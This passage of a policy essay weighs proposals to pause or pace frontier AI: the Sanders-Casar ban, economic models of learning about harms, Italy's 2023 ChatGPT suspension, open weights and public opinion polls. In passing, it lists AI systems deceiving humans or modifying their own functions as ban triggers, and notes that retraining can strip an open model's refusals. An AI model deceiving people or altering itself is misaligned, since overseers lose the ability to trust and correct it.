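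The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of them: the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. These are sensible warning signs but very broad grounds for a ban, since even a weak chatbot can deceive someone. Unless the department set a threshold for each trait, it could forbid almost any model it disliked.

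The pause would start at once and apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. From then on, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan to the department before development and get the department's final approval before public deployment.

The pause has no end date, and its length would depend on politicians with their own interests in it. A Senate majority could prolong it by refusing to confirm the department's leaders, while a president could shorten it by quickly filling the posts with people who would write weak rules. In March, Sanders had used another end condition in a bill to stop the construction of new data centres (U.S. Senate, 2026). That moratorium would last until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI, so any group able to block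 such a law could also prolong the moratorium.

| | Anthropic's June framework | Amodei's waiting period | Sanders-Casar pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Large developers with models above 10^25 operations | New frontier models with significantly greater abilities | Systems trained with 10^25 operations or more |
| What triggers the stop | A missing or poor evaluation, or a finding of significant risk | The arrival of such a model | The passing of the law |
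| What stops | Release, and in extreme cases existing use | Use of the model in frontier AI research | Advanced AI development |
| How long it lasts | Until the developer corrects the fault | 60 to 90 days at first | No set length |
| What ends it | Correction of the fault | The calendar, unless an agency extends the wait | A fully staffed department with clear rules |

The penalties are by far the harshest of any proposal here. People who break the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution, which executives could not treat as a cost of doing business, as they could a $1 million fine. But prosecutors and juries may hesitate to use such heavy penalties when the offence depends on a vague definition, so a milder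 penalty that companies expected to be enforced might deter them more.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill, but Gary Marcus, who signed the 2023 letter, does not. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the country may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, and he has wanted an AI agency since at least 2023. He objects to making the ban permanent and to the United States adopting it alone. Casar acknowledges that people in the industry also object to the United States acting alone. The bill addresses this objection only in part, by directing the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have published a plan that begins with a treaty, but in *How to pace the US frontier* they write that they now think it may be good to start in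 the United States.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both houses and take over in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. He is more likely to sign something like the June framework than a ban, since he has said he does not mind guardrails.

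A weak federal law that overrode state laws could leave the country with less protection than it has now. Mowshowitz and Amodei agree that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further on frontier safety. They also agree that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Otherwise, a developer whose model had passed a month of tests would have little legal reason to act on a danger it discovered the next day.

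## Is it safer to learn about harms before release or through use?

A release gate relies on testers finding the main dangers before the public gets an AI model. Some harms may appear only once many people use the model, and delaying release would reveal little about those. Two economic models of this problem lead to nearly opposite recommendations, mainly because their assumptions about how people learn differ.

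### Why adoption might be gradual

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, the harm begins at an unknown time, an event they call a disaster, and is worse the more capable the technology has become. Some of the sectors that have switched by then cannot switch back. Their example is schools, which might be unable to stop using ChatGPT even after it became clear that it harmed learning.

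At the start, society thinks there is a probability μ that a disaster is coming. It lowers this probability as time passes without one:

yearly change in μ = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

Here λ is the rate at which a disaster arrives, if there is going to be one. Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20 percent and set λ at 0.05, so a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 percent.

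A sector should switch as soon as

this year's gain from switching > μ × λ × η × the loss if it gets stuck

where η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Let *N* and *O* be what the sector produces with the new and the old technology, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ their growth rates, ρ the rate at which people discount the future, and *k* the damage after a disaster as a multiple of *N*. The rule is then

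*N* − *O* > μλη × [*O* ÷ (ρ − *g*ₒ) + (*k* − 1)*N* ÷ (ρ − *g*ₙ)]

The first term in the brackets is the value of everything the old technology would have produced from then on. The second is the harm from the new technology minus its output. Over time, *N* grows relative to *O* and μ falls, so more sectors pass the test, starting with those that have the least potential for harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman worked through an example in which the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output and half the sectors get stuck. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year, and people discount the future at 4 percent. Their formula gives these shares of sectors that should have switched, provided no disaster has happened:

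| Years since the start | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

A technology that improves faster should take longer to reach every sector, for two reasons. The potential damage grows with its capability, so it does more harm if it goes wrong. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a delay gives up a smaller share of them. This holds only when the potential damage is larger than the benefit, and in sectors where it is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

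The waits of 40 to 60 years should not be taken literally, because they depend heavily on how long a disaster would stay hidden. If a disaster took an average of two years to appear instead of 20, then under the same formula every sector would be using the slower-growing technology within 12 years.

Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform might be among the first to adopt the technology when it should be among the last. The ideal remedy is a separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected harm that its companies ignore. If regulators cannot do that, it still helps to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. Both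 remedies are more selective than a release gate, which keeps a model out of every sector.

In this model, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anybody uses it. The model therefore covers delaying use while research continues, and it leaves out the sales that pay for the research. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger simply by waiting. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they accept that a different assumption might justify experiments in a few sectors.

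### When only use reveals the harm

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, calls this assumption "lab learning". It suits medicines and building materials, which behave much the same in a test as outside it, but is less suited to AI when the harm depends on how people react. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

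Laboratory tests can make a technology look safer or more harmful than it turns out to be. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change people's behaviour once everybody uses it. A chatbot may look bad for schools because it makes assessment harder and discourages students, but it could eventually give them individual tutoring.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, therefore built a model in which people learn by using the system. It has two periods. Society chooses a scale of use *x* for the first, from 0 for no use to 1 for full use. If the system is harmful, the harm comes to light with a probability that is also *x*. When nothing bad comes to light, the probability that the system is harmful falls from μ to

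μ(1 − *x*) ÷ [μ(1 − *x*) + 1 − μ]

So with no use people learn nothing, and with full use they learn everything. Let *b* be the benefit of full use in each period, *d* the damage if the system is harmful, and *w* the weight society gives to the second period. If society can abandon a harmful system, full use from the start is worth

(*b* − μ*d*) + *w*(1 − μ)*b*

The first part is what society can expect from the first period. The second is the benefit it goes on to enjoy if the system proves safe. The total is positive when

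μ < (1 + *w*)*b* ÷ (*d* + *wb*)

(Gans's draft has a minus sign in the last bracket, but his payoff formula gives a plus.) Without learning, μ would have to be below a stricter limit, *b* ÷ *d*. It can therefore make sense to adopt a system that looks slightly harmful on balance, because society can drop it if it turns out badly and keep it if it turns out well.

If adoption can't be reversed, much of the caution returns. People who would have adopted the system anyway then have a reason to wait until they know more, though people who would have rejected it may still have a reason to try it on a limited scale.

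### One decision over two periods

Suppose a new AI system can be used for two periods, which count equally. Full use brings a benefit of 10 per period, but there is a 20 percent chance that the system is harmful, in which case it also causes harm of 60 per period. The average value of a period of use is 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −2, so without a way to learn more about the harm, nobody should use the system.

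If waiting reveals whether the system is safe, society gets nothing in the first period and uses the system in the second only if it is safe. The chance of that is 80 percent, so the expected benefit is 0.8 × 10 = 8.

If only use reveals the truth, full use loses 2 on average in the first period and gains the same 8 in the second, for a total of 6. A trial at one-tenth scale loses only 0.2 in the first period, so it is worth 7.8 if it also reveals the truth.

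Now suppose nobody can undo the harm, so it recurs in the second period even after society stops using the system. Full use then loses another 0.2 × 60 = 12, and the trial loses another 1.2.

| Choice in the first period | Harm ends when use ends | Harm recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, if waiting reveals the truth | 8 | 8 |
| Full use | 6 | −6 |
| Trial at one-tenth scale, if it reveals the truth | 7.8 | 6.6 |
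| Never use the system | 0 | 0 |

(In Gans's version of irreversible adoption, the system keeps running and its benefits continue too, which would change −6 to −4 and 6.6 to 6.8.)

The small trial looks like an excellent compromise only if it finds the harm. Under Gans's rule, a trial at one-tenth scale has a one in ten chance of exposing a harmful system. After a clean trial, the probability of harm would still be about 18 percent. Society breaks even at 17 percent, so it would still reject the system and have spent 0.2 for nothing. When the harm is reversible, the trial would need to catch a harmful system more than 82 percent of the time to be worth more than full use. The figure for waiting and laboratory tests is 80 percent.

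*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024) recommends small experiments instead of a pause in development. This advice is in some tension with Gans's own model, in which the best choice is always full use or none when adoption is reversible. Small experiments work well for harms that affect users one at a time. For example, a few thousand patients may be enough to reveal that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. But such experiments work badly for harms that arise because everybody uses the system at once, such as a collapse in demand for some kind of work.

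Neither approach is safer for every harm from frontier AI. Anthropic could measure how well Mythos Preview attacked software before releasing it, which favours waiting, but nobody could have measured its effect on employment that way. Some releases are also easier to reverse than others. The case for learning through use is therefore strongest for a model that its developer can switch off and whose likely harms are gradual and social, and weakest for open weights that might help someone build a biological weapon.

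Tests can cause damage, as in the Hugging Face attack, but in both models damage comes only from adoption, so waiting is harmless. Including damage from tests makes waiting in the example worth less than 8, and a developer has to count the cost of containing the AI system as part of the cost of testing it.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had ChatGPT switched off in the country for four weeks over privacy concerns. It had learned of one problem through use, when a leak on 20 March, four months after ChatGPT's launch, exposed some users' conversations and payment details.

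The Garante's president issued an urgent order on 30 March that temporarily limited OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy. AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the Garante objected mainly that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. OpenAI faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide sales if it disobeyed, and it blocked Italian users the day after the order.

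The company's managers met the authority by video on 5 April and asked it to lift the order. Six days later the Garante set its conditions. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine requirements, and OpenAI had to meet the first seven by 30 April to get the service back:

1. Publish a notice explaining how it used people's data for training, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT.
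2. Give those people a way to object.
3. Let people correct false statements about themselves, or have the data erased if correction was technically impossible.
4. Show users the privacy notice before they registered.
5. Stop treating its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead.
6. Let users object to such training, if it chose legitimate interest.
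7. Ask every user in Italy to state their age, and turn away minors.

The other two had later deadlines. OpenAI had to submit a plan for verifying ages by the end of May and pay for an information campaign in the Italian media.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI had added a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training, according to Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023). The investigation continued for another year and a half. In December 2024, Garante privacy (2024) announced a fine of €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign.

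This regulation was clearer than the American order that took Fable 5 off the market in 2026. OpenAI knew within two weeks exactly what it had to do, and did it in 17 days. But a company can meet these conditions by changing its website and paperwork. A regulator who asked for proof that a model would not deceive people could not list the requirements so clearly.

### Programmers, workarounds and share prices

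The suspension came without warning and applied to only one country, so economists used it as a natural experiment. They compared people or companies in Italy with similar ones elsewhere, before and after the block. Any change that happened only in Italy might then be due to the loss of ChatGPT.

The results for programmers are a good reason for caution. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (April 2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky reported that the output of Italian developers had fallen by about half. They followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. The fall lasted two working days and appeared only in releases, meaning finished versions of a program, by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Only 2.4 percent of those users made a release on a typical day, so the estimate was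 very rough, and the true fall could have been anywhere from about 10 to 90 percent. Other measures of output showed no clear change.

A year later the same two economists replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They studied more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at Monday to Thursday in the weeks before and after the block. This time they found no significant effect on output overall, and their figures make an average fall of more than about 4 percent unlikely.

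Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. For two working days they were about 10 percent more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced programmers closed somewhat fewer reported problems, a fairly routine task. In 2023, ChatGPT may have hindered beginners by often giving wrong answers about code that they did not notice, or by distracting them. Either way, the result is weak evidence about the far stronger coding models of 2026.

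Many programmers also had other tools. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, stayed available in Italy throughout. Others looked for a way around the block. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks, which can hide a user's country, were 52 points higher on Google's 100-point index than a weighted mix of other EU countries would predict. Over the week, they averaged 21 points higher. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9 percent. These figures are evidence that people tried to evade the block, but they don't measure how many succeeded. Many employers forbid such tools on work computers, so evasion was probably easier at home.

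Investors seemed to take the suspension more seriously. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 others in the European Union and Britain that were in the same industries and had similar size and profitability. They treated companies in information and professional services as the most exposed to ChatGPT. During the four weeks, the shares of exposed Italian companies did about 9 percent worse than the comparison predicted. Small and young companies also did worse, by about 7 percent. The Italian market as a whole did not move significantly.

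A month without a chatbot cannot explain a loss of 9 percent. A company worth 15 times its yearly profit would lose only about 0.6 percent of its value if it made no profit for a month. More than half of the gap also came from exposed companies elsewhere in Europe, which beat other European shares by 4.7 percent. The Italian shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors feared lasting trouble over data privacy, which seems more likely than a sudden loss of productivity.

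Their evidence on financial analysts is more convincing, because they compared Italian and foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies. Relative to the foreign analysts, the Italian analysts became about 11 percent less likely to issue a forecast. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the version published in an accounting journal, also reports that forecasts became less accurate. The effect was greater among analysts whose earlier reports suggested that they had used AI.

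None of this gives a useful estimate of the losses a pause in frontier AI would cause. Italy took away a product that people already used, while OpenAI continued its research and the rest of the world kept its access. A pause in training would do almost the reverse, leaving current products in place and delaying better ones. Private networks, which can connect Italians to a model in America, would not help people get around a training pause, because the delayed models would not exist yet.

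Four weeks was also too short to learn about the harms Gans has in mind, such as damage to education, which might take years to appear. To study them, a developer could release a model in randomly chosen regions months before the rest, then compare exam results, hiring and reports of fraud. This experiment would miss harms that cross borders.

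## Should AI research be open, and who should set its pace?

A developer that tests a model in private, or releases it in a few regions first, still decides what outsiders can learn about it. Many researchers object to this and want AI research to be open. But they mean three different things by "open", and a person can want one without the others.

The oldest meaning of open research is that researchers publish their findings. Anyone who reads a paper on a new training method can use it, given enough chips and data. The second meaning, open weights, goes further because it saves other people the work and expense of training. The third is that the public, or people it elects, have a say over what developers build and how fast. This kind of openness doesn't require publication, since a parliament can supervise a laboratory that publishes nothing. Nor does publication ensure public control,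 because a company can release its weights without consulting anybody.

### LAION's public laboratory

LAION, the German non-profit behind one of the main image collections used to train the picture generator Stable Diffusion, asked for all three in its reply to the 2023 pause letter. *Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) called on the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and others to build a publicly funded laboratory for large AI models. It would follow the example of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments jointly fund.

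The new laboratory would have at least 100,000 accelerators, specialised chips for training AI. Experts would run it, and democratically elected institutions in the member countries would oversee it. It would publish its models and give researchers access to the training data, so they could study what a model had learned and from which data. Small companies and public bodies could adapt the models and keep control of their own data.

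This was a large request for 2023. If each chip performed like an H100 and ran at 40 percent of capacity, the laboratory could have repeated GPT-4's training in about six days.

LAION preferred this to a pause for two reasons. Universities, governments and whole countries were coming to depend on a few companies accountable only to their owners, and a pause would not change that. It also thought a pause would not achieve its aim, because companies or states would carry on "in the dark" while public researchers lost the chance to examine advanced systems.

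The second reason, the risk of secret work, was weak against the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed, because that pause left researchers free to study every existing model. It is a much better objection to a pause of many years, during which training gets cheaper. LAION also didn't ask private companies to stop. Its laboratory would have been one more competitor at the frontier, and the others could have copied its models for free.

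The comparison with CERN is also weaker than it looks. CERN can publish its results without giving anyone a collider, but a laboratory that publishes trained models gives away the equipment along with the findings. LAION seems to have recognized part of this problem, because it wanted leading experts to do the riskiest work in separate safety laboratories, with security levels like those in biology. It didn't explain who would decide that a model was too dangerous to leave such a laboratory, or what would then happen to the promise of open models.

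The European think tank Open Future welcomed the idea in *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023). It noted that LAION wanted to democratise AI in two senses, through democratic oversight and through open-sourcing the technology. These aims can conflict, because an elected body that controls the laboratory may vote to keep a model private or to slow down.

The petition drew little support, and nobody has built the laboratory it proposed. openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) records 3,627 signatures between 29 March and 28 June 2023, about an eighth of the pause letter's eventual total. The site lists the petition as failed and never submitted by its author, although the same page gives 1 June as a submission date.

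### Public computing in 2026

Governments have since taken up parts of the idea.

| Project | Size | What is open | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI gigafactories | Up to seven sites, with 75,000 or 100,000 accelerators each | Nothing by default; users buy computing time | Tendering |
| EUROPA, an EU-backed model | More than 400 billion parameters | The model | In development |
| Apertus 1.5, Switzerland | 8 billion and 70 billion parameters | Model, training data and code | Released in July |
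| OMAI, United States | $152 million | Models, data and methods | Computers running since May |

The gigafactories come closest to the hardware in LAION's petition, but their purpose is different. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the three large sites would each have at least 100,000 accelerators, the number in the petition. Industrial partners would pay for most of the €30 billion, and governments would contribute by promising to buy computing time. The only firm EU commitment is about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. The secure public share would therefore be around 7 percent, and an investor with a stake that small doesn't usually decide what the rest is used for.

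The AI gigafactories are also some way off. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives deadlines of 3 December 2026 for one group of bids and 4 February 2027 for the other. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, had granted an extension so that member states could finish their budget procedures. According to Agence Europe, construction could begin in 2027, and each site should start operating within 18 months of its contract being signed. In the first phase a site needs only about 25,000 processors, as many as Europe's most powerful AI factory has now.

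The EU has held a contest to train an open model on the machines it already has. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) announces that a group led by the Italian company Domyn will build a model that covers all 24 official EU languages and performs "at the forefront" of AI worldwide. That ambition looks optimistic given the prize, which is up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year (EuroHPC JU, 2026). If all of EuroHPC's machines together equaled 100,000 H100s, which is a generous assumption, the winner's share at the same 40 percent efficiency would amount to about 3 × 10^25 operations, roughly one and a half times what GPT-4 took. Better algorithms can now achieve much more with that amount of compute than they could in 2023, and several Claude models reached the frontier with less than 10^26 operations. But a leading company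 also has far more compute for the experiments it uses to plan its main run.

Switzerland has the clearest example of a fully open public model. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus on a public machine in Lugano, and outsiders can inspect its data, code and development process (CSCS, 2026). Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) adds that the July version can reason and process more than text. Apertus is much smaller than frontier models, which limits its usefulness and its danger.

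In the United States, the OMAI project funds the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) to build fully open models for scientists. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is paying $75 million and the chip maker Nvidia $77 million. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports that the first computers began running in May. The NSF is also setting up an operations centre for the National AI Research Resource, which shares computing, data and models among researchers. According to SDSC (2026), supercomputing centres in San Diego and Texas will run the operations centre and turn the resource from a pilot into a lasting service.

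Three years on, researchers outside the companies have better machines and some fully open models, but they lack a public laboratory at the frontier. None of these projects gives voters much say over the pace of AI as a whole.

### The open-weights letter of July 2026

The most capable open models come from companies, many of them Chinese. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the best American ones, and some US officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) says the industry responded by pushing to defend open weights.

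On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a letter signed by 25 companies (Fortune, 2026). Nine days later it had 235 signatures, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a signed statement carried by Microsoft, makes a mostly economic case for open models. It says that start-ups, hospitals and universities can build on them without paying frontier prices, while keeping their data and the freedom to switch suppliers. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still consider openness "one of the most important paths to AI safety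 and security". They argue that outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, and that defenders need models as strong as the attackers'. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because those models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

Amodei replied for Anthropic three days later. He denied that the company had ever asked for a ban, and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using open models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals. He added that it would not address his greatest worry, an authoritarian government with the strongest AI, because the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army.

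He agreed with the signatories about access and competition. But he thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more than defenders. He wanted mandatory safety tests, like those he had proposed in June, for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would have to be global and include China, which he thought possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

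Both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with free ones. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and many of the other signatories either rent out computers or buy AI services and want them to be cheaper. Google and OpenAI signed even though they also depend on closed models, but the letter didn't oblige them to publish anything.

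*Pacing the Frontier* appeared four days after the open-weights letter, with signatures from senior people at several of the same companies. The two statements don't explicitly contradict each other, but it would be very difficult to control the pace of frontier development if anyone could download and improve the models. None of the companies linked to both statements has explained how it would be done.

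### Does openness make AI safer?

The signatories rely heavily on a comparison with open-source software, where many people can read the code and repair it. The comparison holds for finding flaws but not for fixing them. When someone patches a flaw in a web server, the people who run that server want the patch and install it. If researchers discover that an open model will help design a pathogen and publish a safer version, the person who wants a pathogen will keep the old copy.

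Retraining can remove an open model's safeguards, and the separate classifiers that guard a company's service don't come with the weights. Someone who runs the model at home leaves no record that the developer could monitor. An open model's potential for misuse therefore depends on what it can do after someone has tried to remove its refusals.

How much that matters depends on the kind of attack. In cybersecurity, defenders gain from a strong open model too. Vetted access to closed models serves large companies well, but safeguards may block requests from a small security firm that no developer has approved. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, considers Anthropic's cyber concerns credible, but says restrictions may favour big AI companies and won't keep capable attackers from getting what they want. It lists authorised security testing and analysing sensitive data among the good uses of open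 models.

The case for openness is weaker in biology. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with covid vaccines. Outside scrutiny would not make vaccine manufacture much faster. Amodei presents this risk as a worry to test rather than an established fact, but it is a strong reason to test before publishing.

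Openness can also speed up the race. A developer that is behind can download a strong model and spend its chips on improving it. The signatories defend distillation too, as a normal way to improve models, though they accept targeted laws against unlawful copying. Published findings have a similar effect, because a more efficient training method lets more developers reach a dangerous level with the chips they already own. Even knowing about one another's progress can make rivals less careful, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Safety findings are the best candidates for publication, but they can be hard to separate from findings that speed up development. Anthropic, for example, redacted much of METR's evidence on the grounds that it could help others accelerate.

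Closed development, however, gives a few companies a great deal of power. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026), an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, points out that the same company trains the model, owns the machines it runs on and changes the rules of use whenever it likes. Customers can't transfer their history with one model to a rival. The essay calls a world dominated by such companies "authoritarian in structure", even if they mean well.

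Open weights partly address the problem of concentrated power. A hospital with its own copy of a model keeps it when the developer changes its terms or a government orders the service switched off, as happened with Fable 5. But whoever owns enough chips to train the next model still controls it. If Meta or Moonshot stops publishing weights, its users keep an ageing model and have no say in the decision. Concentrated power is therefore a better argument for public oversight than for publishing everything.

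The claim that openness makes AI safer seems right for safety findings and for models that are weak or well understood. It is doubtful for models that are strong at hacking, and probably false for models that give real help with biological weapons.

### Where open research meets the release gate

Harari wanted to leave research free but hold back release. A company can do this with a closed model by keeping it in-house while researchers study it. Open weights don't allow that separation, because publishing them is both research and deployment. Other scientists need the weights to check a result or build on it, but anyone in the world who downloads them can also put the system to use.

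A law that requires AI models to pass a test before release has to treat publishing a model's weights as either research or deployment. If publishing counts as research, any developer that fails the test can publish the weights instead of selling the model. Counting it as deployment prevents this, but a university must then pass the same review as OpenAI before it can share its work. Evaluators would also have to test the model with the changes a determined stranger might make, because the release of open weights can't be reversed. This is a much stricter test than evaluating the model as its developer serves it.

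LAION faced this problem within months of its petition, when EU legislators were drafting rules for large models. LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* asked them to exempt open-source models from duties meant for closed services, and to make other duties proportionate to risk. Academic groups across Europe and an association of more than 400 German AI companies supported the letter. But LAION also proposed a release gate run by the public instead of a company. The highest-risk systems, as identified by broad scientific consensus, would be tested in a sandbox with strong security controls, inside public computing facilities.

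Supervised access builds on the same idea. Researchers would work with the full weights on the laboratory's secure machines but could not take a copy away. They could study the model's internal workings, retrain it to see what it can do without its safeguards, and publish their findings after a check for dangerous details.

| Kind of access | What outside researchers can do | Can anyone withdraw it? |
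|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer service | Test the model's answers | Yes |
| Supervised access to the weights | Examine and retrain the model on secure machines | Yes |
| Open weights | The same, anywhere, and share altered versions | No |
| Weights, data and code | Also trace what the model learned from and repeat the training | No |

Supervised access would preserve most of the scientific value of open weights with much less risk. It would not help a small company that wants a cheap model of its own. The independence of the research would depend on who grants access, since a developer that chooses the researchers can exclude its critics. A public laboratory could run supervised access better than a company could, and the case for a facility like the one LAION proposed is stronger for this purpose than for the one in its original petition.

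Other compromises apply to the model itself. Developers could publish every model that tests below a set level of danger and withhold the rest, as Amodei's plan would allow. They could also wait to release a model's weights until defenders have had time to work with it. Modular training might one day let a developer leave the dangerous parts out of a published model. Amodei mentions research on it by AE Studio and Anthropic, but calls such methods only promising.

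In a paper with a team of 26 researchers, Krueger proposes a far more restrictive plan, in which factories stop making chips that can train AI and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models. This would enforce a pause even if chips were stolen or smuggled. The team estimates that governments could find and control more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. Open research on large models would largely end, because nobody could alter one and run the result without permission. Whoever kept the list of approved models would have enormous power, so the plan makes it urgent to settle who that should be.

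### Can the companies pace themselves?

At present, companies mostly set the pace of AI research. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes Sam Altman as saying that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. Austin replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

The same is true of Amodei, who wants to go slower. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) is the sharpest reply to Amodei's first essay. Dave Karpf, who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei is sincere. But he objects that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise the plan whenever it gets in the way. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. Karpf would rather see regulators enforce the law more aggressively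 and hold companies liable for harm.

In his best argument, Karpf doubts that the embedded evaluators would stay independent when the company's own staff earn far more. Unlike bank supervisors, they would have no government backing. He has seen entry-level jobs at Anthropic advertised at around $400,000, and an evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. If evaluators earn the same, somebody with a stake in the company is probably paying them. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

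Two months later, Anthropic postponed a training run at some risk to its position, which is slight evidence against the charge that commercial interests always prevail. METR also takes no money from the companies it assesses. But neither fact means an evaluator can stop anything. Karpf's objection is a stronger argument for establishing evaluators in law, paying them from a common fund and barring them from moving straight to the company they examined than for doing without them.

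### What the polls asked

Voters would probably set a slower pace. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls in which 55 to 77 percent of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or wanted companies to slow down or stop.

| Pollster and dates (2026) | Sample and margin of error | Question | Result | Democrats / Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
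| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters, ±3 | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly | 64% / 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 43% slow down, 12% stop | 68% / 41% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 | Should companies stop or slow down until their systems' safety can be evaluated, keep the current pace, or move faster? | 47% slow down, 30% stop | Not published |
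| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 | Is AI technology developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast | 76% / 54% |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters, ±3.4 | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly | 82% / 59% |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls are the most useful pair to compare because they took place within two weeks of each other and offered nearly the same four choices. The share who wanted to slow down or stop differed by 22 points, far more than sampling error could explain, and support for a complete stop was 12 percent in one poll and 30 percent in the other. Quinnipiac added "until their safety can be evaluated" to both options, which gave respondents a reason and an end point, while CBS gave neither. The wording probably accounts for much of the gap, though the pollsters also recruited their respondents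 differently.

This suggests that many Americans support a pause that has a purpose and a condition for lifting it, and that few want AI stopped outright. But none of the five questions mentioned China, slower medical progress or any other possible drawback. And people who feel that AI is moving "too fast" may still oppose every bill that would slow it down.

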